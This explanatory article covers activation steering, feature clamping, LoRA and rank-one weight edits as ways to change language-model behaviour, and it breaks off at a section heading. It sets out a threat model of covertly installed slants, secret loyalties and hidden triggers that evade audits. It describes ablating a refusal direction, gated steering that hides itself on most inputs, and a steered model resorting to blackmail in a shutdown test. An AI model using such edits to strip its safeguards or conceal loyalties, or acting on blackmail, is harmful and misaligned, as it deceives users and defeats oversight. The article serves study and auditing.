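# Activation steering and feature editing as ways to install chosen behavior in language models

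## How a model's behavior can be changed from the inside

Activation steering and feature editing change how a large language model behaves by altering numbers inside it, without new instructions or the usual retraining. A language model is a program that predicts, piece by piece, how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The best-known demonstration of steering came in May 2024, when the AI company Anthropic released a version of Claude online for 24 hours that brought most conversations around to the Golden Gate Bridge. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* explains that researchers had found a pattern of internal activity that appears when Claude reads about the bridge and had strengthened it,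 without using hidden instructions or extra training.

In principle, a developer could do the same with a pattern that corresponds to a political position or a particular company, without telling users. How well that would work and who could notice depend on how the model is built.

### From text to numbers

A language model works on tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts to the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then replaces each number with a vector, a long list of numbers it has learned for that token.

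The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The vector for "bat" may begin with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose the traces of the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The feed-forward part then works on each token's vector separately. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, follows the design of Meta's openly released Llama models and has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

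Neither part of a layer replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes something from it, and adds the result. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, a layer turns the vector x into

x′ = x + Attn(x), and then x″ = x′ + FFN(x′),

where Attn also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the total at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the probabilities from which the next token comes. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel through which the parts of a model communicate across layers and positions. That makes it an obvious place to intervene. If somebody adds a vector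 of their own to the stream halfway up, every later layer reads it just as it reads what the earlier layers wrote.

A language model uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the entries of the matrices that each layer applies. Training sets them, and afterward they stay fixed from one conversation to the next. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a text, including everything in the residual stream. They differ from text to text and are lost after the computation unless someone records them.

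### Concepts as directions

A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and steering depends on the idea that certain directions in this space have a meaning. The classic example comes from older word-vector models, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" and adding the difference to "king" gives a vector near "queen". This suggests that the difference is a direction from male to female. Researchers call the general claim the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which held that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

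A linear probe is a classifier that reads such a direction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains it with an imaginary model of three neurons. A researcher gives the model many texts about cats and averages the activations to get the cat direction, [0.8, 0, 0.35]. To score a new text, the probe multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in the cat direction and adds the products. Activations of [0.9, 0.1, 0.3] score about 0.83, so the text is probably about cats, while activations of [0.1, 0.9, 0] score 0.08. Real probes usually learn their direction from examples with and without the concept. A common version averages the score over all tokens in the text, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses it as a baseline. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe by Bürger and colleagues that read activations at the twelfth layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama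 model and distinguished true statements from false ones with 94 percent accuracy.

A single direction does not capture every concept. Lee and colleagues report that language models appear to store the days of the week in a circle. The well-known word arithmetic above is also not very dependable, since one set of word vectors solved 75 percent of the analogies in an early test but fewer than 30 percent in a larger one. Researchers also have to test for the right concept. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes told black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but told "my stones" from "your stones" with 99 percent accuracy. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim about a direction tied to one model, one layer, one concept and one set of test texts.

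The survey also distinguishes between information being present in a model's activations and the model using it. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it to produce its answer, a researcher has to change the activations along the corresponding direction and see whether the output changes accordingly. The survey lists political perspective, liberal or conservative, among the concepts that have a linear direction. Kim and colleagues found this direction in three models of about 7 billion weights, and both reading it and intervening on it worked best in the middle layers.

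### Four places to act

To change a model's behavior, a developer can edit the prompt, train the weights, modify the activations, or calculate a change to the weights.

A company that builds a product on a language model usually places its own text, the system prompt, before whatever the user types. This doesn't change the model's weights, and it affects the activations only through attention, as any text does. Anyone who can send text to the model can use this method. The prompt is stored on a server in ordinary language, so anyone who obtains it can read what the developer wanted.

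**Fine-tuning.** Here the developer trains a finished model further on chosen examples, and an optimization procedure shifts the weights, step by step, until the wanted answers become more probable. In full fine-tuning every weight may move, which for GPT-3 took 1.2 terabytes of graphics-card memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the cheaper method that many developers now use. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with

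W′ = W + BA.

The rank is the width of the thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 1 trains 8,192. On GPT-3, LoRA reduced the memory needed for training to 350 gigabytes and the file stored for each new version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The developer can keep the add-on separate and swap it for another, or permanently add BA to W, after which the model runs as fast as before.

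A small amount of training capacity is often enough to change a model's behavior. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the model's own weights, matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instruction data. It fell behind when the data exceeded what the add-on could hold and, in some settings, when each weight update used a large batch of examples. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of example answers, even a rank 1 add-on was enough. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, that means training about 3 million numbers. Any claim that internal edits save resources should therefore be tested against LoRA, which already needs far fewer than retraining a whole model.

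Fine-tuning requires either the weights themselves or a provider that trains the model on a customer's behalf. The second option is becoming less available. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was restricting its self-serve fine-tuning. According to the company's message, reproduced in the developer forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, and models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model. Anyone can still fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the form of the change depends on the method. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures.

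Software can also change the activations in a model's residual stream while the model runs. It may add a steering vector, a direction that pushes the behavior one way, or hold a feature at a chosen value whatever the input. A feature here is a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network trained on the model's activations. It often matches a concept that people can name. In the bridge demonstration, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, Anthropic added the bridge feature's vector to Claude's internal representation of every word.

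Changing a model this way requires control of the machine or the serving software, which ordinary customers lack because they can only send and receive text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that control, as does the company that hosts a closed one. The weights don't change. During the bridge demonstration, the model file would have been identical to the previous day's, because the whole change consisted of a vector and some code in the serving software. The behavior stops when the operator removes the code.

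**A direct edit.** The last option is to calculate a small change to the weights and write it in. The standard example is ROME, or Rank-One Model Editing, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced for facts. ROME treats one matrix in a feed-forward block as a memory that returns a certain output vector, the value, for a certain input vector, the key. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) sets out the steps for a case in which the model should answer "England" where the correct answer is "France":

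1. Run the model on the subject of the fact and record the vector that enters the matrix. This is the key, k.
2. Search for an output vector that would make the model answer "England". This is the new value, v.
3. Compute a matrix Δ such that (W + Δ)k ≈ v, and add it to W.

The matrix Δ has rank one, so it is the product of a single column and a single row of numbers. The search in the second step uses the same kind of optimization as training, but it optimizes one vector and leaves the weights unchanged. In its original form, the method edits one fact at a time and in only one direction. After an edit that gives Seattle a new landmark, the model still needs a second edit to connect the landmark back to the city. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME and other editing methods to moral judgments, which are closer to dispositions than facts about places are.

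A direct edit requires access to the weights and the ability to replace the file the model runs from. The edit persists in every copy of that file, needs no extra code, and doesn't change the file's size. In form it resembles a rank-one LoRA add-on merged into a single matrix, but the developer arrives at the numbers differently.

### The argument to be tested

Put together, these techniques suggest a worry about power, with three premises.

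1. Internal edits, whether to activations or directly to weights, set a model's dispositions (its stable tendencies to answer or act in a certain way across many inputs) more precisely and more cheaply than fine-tuning does.
2. Ideological slants, secret loyalties and hidden triggers are dispositions that such edits can reach.
3. The edits are hard to find afterward.

If all three hold, whoever controls a model gains a cheap and hidden means of influence over everyone who relies on it.

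When Anthropic announced the bridge demonstration, it called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" but did not claim that it required fewer resources than fine-tuning. It described fine-tuning, by contrast, as using extra data to create one black box that tweaks another. Precision here means both how reliably the wanted behavior appears and how far everything else stays the same. The conclusion depends heavily on this premise, because a person with access to the weights can fine-tune the model anyway. If internal edits work no better than LoRA and require no fewer resources, the danger may still be real, but the edits add little to it.

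The second premise covers behaviors that differ in how hard they are to install. A slant, a systematic lean toward one political position, looks close to the directions that researchers have already found. A secret loyalty, an undisclosed tendency to serve a particular person or body, requires more than making the model mention a name often, since the model has to act differently when that party's interests are at stake. A hidden trigger is a condition in the input that switches a behavior on, so the edit must have no effect most of the time. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models. That training is fine-tuning, however, so the finding doesn't settle whether steering or a direct edit can do the same.

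The third premise concerns concealment. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee distinguishes two ways this can happen. Tests may fail to reveal the loyalty, or company policy and practical barriers may keep evaluators from the information they need. An auditor with black-box access sees only a model's outputs, while one with white-box access also sees its weights and activations.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) argues that well-resourced actors have a growing incentive to influence AI systems covertly, because governments and AI developers now use them in national security, policy and the building of new models. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, considers an extreme scenario in which an attacker plants secret loyalties in advanced AI systems by tampering with their training data, then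 uses those systems to seize power.

If a concept is a direction along which a developer can steer a model, an auditor can also use that direction to detect the concept. In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* (2024), the interpretability researcher Atticus Geiger lists prediction, control and understanding of models together as what the field might deliver. Anthropic has used one concept for both detection and steering, according to Astral Codex Ten. While testing its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company built a probe for the concept of being in a test, which registered 8 to 17 percent of the time. It then suppressed that concept to see whether the model behaved worse, and certain kinds of misconduct rose modestly. Probes for loyalties and slants may need only a handful of positive examples, if the finding in the title of *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of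 Positive Examples* (2026) carries over to them.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* proposes that auditors check whether a model gives one person or organization a special status in guiding its actions, compared with similar ones. According to the agenda, this status will probably be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about a famous person, and its traces will probably be fainter when a narrow trigger sets off the behavior. Auditors also need white-box access to use these tools, and for a closed model only the company that runs it can grant that access.

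## Steering vectors and feature clamping

To change a running model, a developer needs a direction in its activation space and a rule for how far to push along it. The direction is usually either a steering vector, computed by comparing the model's activations on two sets of texts, or a feature chosen from the many that a sparse autoencoder learns.

### From two sets of texts to a vector

Suppose a developer wants a model to write more formally. They collect pairs of texts on the same subject, one formal and one casual, run the model on each, and record the activations at one layer. A real residual stream has thousands of numbers at each token, and a real collection would have dozens of pairs or more. With three numbers and two pairs, the records could look like this:

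| Text | Activations |
|---|---|
| Formal, first pair | [1.8, 1.0, 0.4] |
| Formal, second pair | [1.4, 1.4, 0.2] |
| Casual, first pair | [0.9, 1.1, 0.7] |
| Casual, second pair | [0.7, 1.3, 1.1] |

The formal texts average [1.6, 1.2, 0.3] and the casual ones [0.8, 1.2, 0.9]. Subtracting the casual average from the formal one gives the steering vector

v = [0.8, 0, −0.6].

Researchers call this a difference-of-means vector. The middle number cancels because both groups have the same average there. If that number tracks how much a text is about the weather, the averages match because the texts in each pair share a subject. The difference in style remains, but so do accidental differences. If the formal texts all happen to be longer, v is partly a direction for length, and the model will write longer replies as well as more formal ones.

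To steer, the software adds the vector to the residual stream at the chosen layer, at each token:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is what the model computed and α is the steering strength. If h is [1.0, 2.0, 0.5] and α is 1, the later layers receive [1.8, 2.0, −0.1]. If α is −1, they receive [0.2, 2.0, 1.1], and the reply should become more casual.

Using v as a probe shows how large these pushes are. The average formal text scores 1.1, the average casual text 0.1 and h 0.5. A strength of 1 lifts h to 1.5, already past the average formal text. A strength of 4 lifts it to 4.5, far outside the collection's range, so the later layers have to process numbers unlike those they normally get. The push is also the same size whatever the starting score, so a strength of 1 lifts a token already at the formal average of 1.1 to 2.1.

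### Texts, layer and strength

The method has several settings, which developers mostly choose by trial and error. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested how much steering depends on the activations used to build the vector in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. They used three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion weights and 20 target behaviors, such as mentioning cats, flattering the user, refusing requests and giving wrong answers. The steered models answered general questions unrelated to the target behavior, and another language model judged each answer. An answer counted as a success only if it showed the target behavior and was still readable.

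Many methods average activations over texts that already show the behavior, such as replies full of emoji. In this test, averaging over finished replies alone was the weakest option, succeeding 20 percent of the time. The best simple option, at 48 percent, was to give the model an instruction to use emoji, followed by a question, and to record activations only at the last token, before the model had written anything. Ye and colleagues conclude that a useful vector captures what the model is about to do. Activations recorded after the behavior has appeared still contain information about it, but steering with them is much less effective at producing it. The best results in all three models came from prompts that combined an instruction with three demonstrations and stopped just before the target word.

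These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried many combinations of layer and strength and kept the best score for each condition. Even so, the best simple method worked 59 percent of the time on Google's Gemma model and 34 percent on Meta's Llama. A developer who copies a method from one model to another can't assume it will work equally well.

Most studies apply the vector in the middle layers of the model. The usual explanation is that the early layers are still processing the meaning of the words, while the last layers are already computing the prediction of the next token.

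Steering strengths cannot be compared directly across models, because the length of the residual stream vector varies widely. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that its length at the steered layer averaged about 1,577 in a small Qwen model, 772 in a small Gemma model and 35 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They therefore tried strengths of up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively, since a strength that is large for Llama would have little effect on Qwen.

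Steering that is too weak has no effect, and steering that is too strong makes the model repeat itself or write nonsense. There is often a usable range in between, which Durmus and colleagues called a sweet spot. Its upper end is hard to find because automatic checks, which usually look for loops and replies of abnormal length, can miss damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings at which these checks detected no damage, although the variety of words in the output had fallen to a third of its normal level. Published claims that a steered model stays fluent therefore depend a good deal on how the researchers measured fluency.

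### Removing a direction and learning one

Developers can also take a direction out. If v has length 1, as it does in the example, the formula is

h′ = h − (h · v)v,

where h · v is the score from before. With h at [1.0, 2.0, 0.5] the score is 0.5, so the software subtracts [0.4, 0, −0.3] and leaves [0.6, 2.0, 0.8], which scores exactly zero. This is removal by projection, or ablation. It needs no strength setting, because it takes away however much of the direction is present.

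The best-known use concerns refusals. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests in each of 13 open-weight chat models. When they removed this single direction at every layer and token, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, even though their developers had put considerable effort into training them to refuse. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

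However, a score of zero isn't always neutral. In the formality example, the casual texts average 0.1, so a reply whose score drops to zero is as casual as those texts. A developer who set the score to zero to make the model indifferent to style would instead make it informal. The effect of removal depends on the model's ordinary scores, so developers have to measure them.

A third way to get a vector is to learn it. The developer writes prompts with the replies they want, freezes the model's weights, and uses an optimizer to adjust only v so that those replies become more probable. A penalty usually keeps the model's other predictions near what they were. For a residual stream of width 4,096, this trains 4,096 numbers, half as many as the smallest LoRA add-on for a single square matrix of that width. The procedure is very close to fine-tuning. It uses the same kind of data and optimizer,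 and differs mainly in that the result is added to the activations, so the contrast between steering and training is weaker for learned vectors than for averaged ones.

Learned vectors seem to be a better tool than difference-of-means vectors. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, John Hewitt (2026) writes that they steer better and degrade the text less. They can also behave strangely. In his own experiments, Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model toward a different task, such as negative sentiment, at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated third one.

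Hewitt deliberately built vectors that violate the simple assumption that a direction stands for a concept and more strength means more of that concept, so they don't show that ordinary vectors behave this way. Some researchers would call them unnatural for that reason. He replies that an average over activations is an odd object too, and that nobody has defined what would make one vector more natural than another. He advises researchers to expect that a network may process any intervention in a complicated way, and to rely on strong tests. The advice also applies to anyone who receives a steered model, since a vector that looks harmless at one strength may do something else at another.

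### Applying a vector only sometimes

A plain steering vector acts on every input. A developer who wants a model to refuse legal questions but answer everything else needs a condition, or gate:

h′ = h + g(h)αv

The gate g(h) is 1 when the activations meet the condition and 0 when they don't. In the example, where the middle number tracks the weather, g could be 1 when that number is above 1.5. The activations [1.0, 2.0, 0.5] would then pass, and the model would discuss the weather formally. If the middle number were 0.3, g would be 0 and the software would add nothing.

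Lee and colleagues published this method in 2025 as conditional activation steering and presented it as a way to program refusals. They computed an ordinary refusal vector and a condition vector, which came from prompts that did and didn't belong to a category. The software compared a prompt's activations with the condition vector and added the refusal vector only if they were similar enough. Developers could combine conditions to make a model refuse prompts containing hate speech or adult content, or refuse everything outside one permitted subject.

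A gate can also vary the strength instead of switching it on and off. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, analyzed a widely discussed case in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of a very small Qwen model without training it. The small model had a habit of getting stuck in loops. Astra made short synthetic texts with and without repetition and computed a direction from the difference. The resulting change, which Astra wrote into the weights, has the same effect as

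h′ = h + (s · h)v,

where s · h is a score that reads the current activations and sets how hard to push. Wang and colleagues call this a form of activation steering. When they trained the sensing vector s instead of fixing it, the small model improved further. Directions from the short synthetic texts also worked substantially better than directions from the model's real attempts at problems.

A gate with a threshold conceals steering better than one that scales smoothly, because it adds nothing below the threshold and so leaves the model's output unchanged on most inputs. A smooth gate has some effect on nearly all inputs, though often a tiny one. Both kinds depend on how well the direction they read picks out the intended inputs. For example, if a condition vector for legal advice also responds to contracts in a novel, it will trigger refusals there too.

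### Hundreds of concepts

Early steering work usually dealt with a handful of traits. In a 2026 *Science* paper, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues extracted vectors for 512 concepts, including fears, moods, places, kinds of expert and famous people. They trained a predictor to distinguish activations with a concept from those without it, then took the directions the predictor relied on most, rather than subtracting averages. They found that larger models were more steerable.

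If that trend holds, it matters for the argument's first premise, that internal edits set dispositions precisely and with little effort. The finding suggests that steering doesn't weaken as models grow, at least for models with open weights. It doesn't settle how precise the steering is, because a model that is easy to push toward a concept may also change in other respects. Most of the 512 concepts are also subjects, moods or manners of speaking. A mood shows in almost any sentence a model writes, but a disposition such as favoring one company shows only when the model has a choice to make.

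In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent character traits. The procedure requires only a trait's name and a short description. From these, a language model writes opposing instructions, such as to flatter the user or to be frank, and questions that could bring out the trait. The target model answers the questions under both sets of instructions. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations over the two sets of answers. The main examples were malice, flattery and a tendency to make up facts.

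The researchers could also use the same vectors to measure a model's character. By tracking the score along a persona vector, they could see a trait grow during fine-tuning, and they could estimate beforehand which training data would bring it out. They also added the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Because the added vector already supplied the trait, training changed the weights less to produce it, and once the vector was removed, the model was less likely to show the trait than after ordinary fine-tuning.

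Chen's group averaged over answers, which was the weak option in experiments by Ye and colleagues. Ye's group notes that the two studies reach different conclusions about source texts. The instruction may explain part of the difference. When Ye's group kept the instruction in front of the answer and averaged over both, success rose from 20 to 43 percent. The question seems unsettled for character traits, since Ye's group tested only a few.

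### Clamping a feature

A developer has to know what to look for before making a steering vector, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of features that people then have to interpret.

The autoencoder approximately reconstructs the activations at one layer from a small number of features. It has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions. The one Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used for Llama has about 65,000 features for a stream of 4,096 dimensions. The first half of the autoencoder computes a value for each feature, and nearly all of these values are zero on any given token. The second half multiplies each active feature's value by that feature's direction and adds up the results. The autoencoder is trained to match the original activations closely while using few features at a time. Because few are active at once, each often ends up with a recognizable role.

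Take the activations [1.0, 2.0, 0.5] again, and suppose that two features are active. One, which people have labeled "weather", has the direction [0, 1, 0] and the value 2.0. The other, "travel", has the direction [0.6, 0, 0.8] and the value 1.0. Together they give

2.0 × [0, 1, 0] + 1.0 × [0.6, 0, 0.8] = [0.6, 2.0, 0.8].

The autoencoder has missed [0.4, 0, −0.3], which lies along the formality direction from before. This autoencoder has no feature for formality, so a developer who looked only at its list of features would not know that the model represents formality.

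Feature clamping sets one feature to a target value and leaves the other features and the remainder alone. In the residual stream that comes to

h′ = h + (target value − current value) × d,

where d is the feature's direction. To clamp "travel" at 5, the software adds 4 × [0.6, 0, 0.8], or [2.4, 0, 3.2], and the later layers receive [3.4, 2.0, 3.7]. On a token where the feature is inactive, it adds five times the direction instead. On a token where the value is already 5, it adds nothing. To switch the feature off, it clamps the value at zero, which here means subtracting the direction once.

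Clamping differs from an ordinary steering vector mainly in that it changes the feature by whatever amount is needed to reach a set value, rather than adding the same amount every time. A clamped travel feature is therefore equally active in a fact about railways and a recipe for soup. Clamping also requires running the autoencoder alongside the model to compute the feature's current value at every token. Many experiments skip this step and add a fixed multiple of the feature's direction, which amounts to using a labeled steering vector. The term "feature steering" can refer to either method.

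Neither version isolates a feature completely. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so 65,000 features have to overlap. Pushing along one feature slightly changes the activations of its neighbors, and these changes can become large at high strength.

### Golden Gate Claude and after

The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used a feature from a much larger autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and the largest had 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. The researchers clamped this feature at ten times the highest value it had reached on ordinary text, and the model then said it was the bridge when asked about its physical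 form.

At the time, this was strong evidence that a feature found in a large commercial model could drive the model's behavior as well as describe it. It was less clearly evidence of precision, because the intervention changed more than the model's attitude toward bridges. The model described itself as a bridge, and the public version brought the subject up where it made no sense. This odd behavior made the demonstration appealing, but such a strong intervention would be useless for installing a disposition without users noticing.

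Anthropic also let some outside developers try the method. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek*, they got access to a subset of Claude's features, with documentation and sample code, and were expected to share their projects and feedback in return. Anthropic did not intend the short-lived interface for finished products and warned that it could change or discontinue it at any time. Since then, outsiders who wanted to clamp features have mostly used open-weight models. For example, Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* describes how the startup trained an autoencoder on Llama 3 8B. Goodfire found that training on a million real chat conversations produced the most useful features for a chatbot, and it used software to label the features.

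Enthusiasm for autoencoders then cooled. Astral Codex Ten recounts that teams who mapped the same model got different results, and that a feature labeled "God" could respond to any vaguely religious or awestruck text, or to unrelated text. On practical tasks such as lie detection, the maps mostly did no better than simpler methods.

### What a label tells you

People or language models usually label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The label therefore describes when the feature is active, and may not describe what the model will do when a developer clamps it.

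Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in a small Qwen model that was most active on "as an AI" disclaimers. Without steering, the model included such a disclaimer in 87.5 percent of its answers to questions about its identity. If a label based on those texts described what the feature causes, strengthening the feature should have preserved the disclaimers. Instead, at a strength of 500 the model dropped them and wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at 1,000 they were gone. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, which makes this result somewhat hard to interpret. A parallel result in Gemma is clearer. Steering at a strength of 200 in the opposite direction replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we", and the text passed all of the researchers' coherence tests.

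The researchers also weakened three features connected with philosophy, disclaimers and wonder while the model wrote a recipe for tomato soup or explained how to change a tire. Weakening any one feature left the answers intact, but weakening all three at once reduced them to sentence skeletons full of placeholder words. Testing the features one at a time would therefore have missed this side effect. A strict detector found the pattern in 7 of 72 completions, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers made equally large changes in random directions, so the size of the change was not the cause.

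The researchers studied this most closely in two models with only about 2 billion weights, and they added fixed amounts instead of clamping. But Anthropic has seen a related problem in its own, much larger models. Its *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of preliminary results, begins with an example in which a model is asked what color grass is. Two features were active on the word "green", in similar layers and with similar example texts, and both raised the probability of words for green. Weakening one changed the answer from green to red, but weakening the other had no effect. The second feature fed into later features for writing colors as hexadecimal codes, the six-character strings that web pages use. When Anthropic's researchers asked for the code for green, weakening this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

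They then collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick it out. A score of 0 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. Given only the texts that most activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Information about which later features each candidate feeds into improved the score to 0.381, and all the information together improved it to 0.355. Choosing among look-alike features by their descriptions is therefore still closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking.

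The same work also steered Claude Haiku 4.5 in a well-known test where a model learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku 4.5 generally recognizes the test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one of several features labeled with desperation made it resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. Anthropic interprets the first feature as related to acting on desperation and the others as related to describing it.

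Installing a disposition through a feature requires one that changes how the model behaves, not just what it talks about. A model trained on a large part of the internet will have features for loyalty, partisanship and deceit, because people write about these things. Many loyalty features will make the model talk about loyalty when turned up, which is conspicuous and useless to a developer who wants loyal behavior. A suitable feature may exist, as it did for desperation, but the developer has to find it by steering with one candidate after another and observing how the model behaves.

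### Do models need an autoencoder at all?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because a model's individual neurons looked uninterpretable. The feed-forward part of each layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the incoming activations, and the layer adds that number times the neuron's fixed vector to the residual stream. Older work found neurons that responded to several unrelated things, including one in an image model that fired for cat faces and the fronts of cars. The accepted explanation, superposition, was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts share neurons.

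On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped establish that view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mostly wrong. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, which foxes' faces and flames also have. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports on a preliminary audit of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The audit estimated that nearly 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks that when a neuron responds to several things, those responses usually grew out of one another. For example, one neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

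A neuron's job can be surprisingly narrow. The newsletter thezvi, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron for the sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase turns out better than the expensive one. Mowshowitz considers the work important but partly oversold. He warns against reading it as a jump from 1.7 percent of neurons to 90 percent, because the two figures are not comparable. The 1.7 percent figure comes from Cammarata's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning.

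Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, and he finds the essay's standard for a single meaning too loose. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it, since a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something quite different when it fires together with another neuron. The experiment with three features that did damage only jointly gives this objection some support. The policy writer Dean Ball, in his hopeful response *The Beauty of Something Grown*, published in Hyperdimensional, also acknowledges that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about the neurons and wrong about what follows.

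Other work also supports this case. Before the essay appeared, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had shown in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do, so explaining a given behavior takes no more neurons than features. A second Goodfire post, summarized by testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, reports that switching off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised one kind of model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. In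 the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

A neuron in a language model adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, with a strength that depends on the input. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap call it a "context-gated steering vector". Developers build the same thing by hand when they combine a vector with a gate, but the model already contains hundreds of thousands of them. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons in open-weight models by reading their descriptions, steered with the neurons' output vectors, and found that these worked about as well as vectors from trained methods. They needed no labeled examples or autoencoder.

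Changing a single neuron can sometimes give a model a different identity, but usually doesn't. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers raised and then lowered the activation of each of a model's 442,368 neurons, asking the model each time who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, just under 4 percent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, though nobody had chosen these identities in advance. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

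Steering fewer of the numbers in a model's activations may also work better and cause fewer side effects. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2 7B on yes-or-no questions, where it scored 70.5 percent without steering. Steering all 128 numbers of one attention component with the better of two existing methods raised the score to 73.7 percent. Steering only the 84th number raised it to 74.5 percent, and steering four well-chosen numbers raised it further. Adding two harmful numbers to those four lowered it again. Steering along a whole vector changes helpful and harmful numbers together, which would explain some of the side effects of ordinary steering vectors. The result for the 84th number overstates the benefit of steering a single number, because the researchers tried about 32 numbers in that component and reported a very good one. The paper's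 full method is more convincing because it picks its numbers beforehand, by how consistently they differ between good and bad examples. It steers at most 100 numbers and still outperformed methods that steer hundreds or thousands.

If Goodfire and Shone and Dunlap are right, finding components that can steer a model's behavior is easier than it was in 2024, because anyone with the weights, including auditors, can search the existing neurons instead of training an autoencoder. A neuron's label, like a feature's, is still open to doubt until someone changes the neuron's activation and checks the effect.

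### The largest laboratories change course

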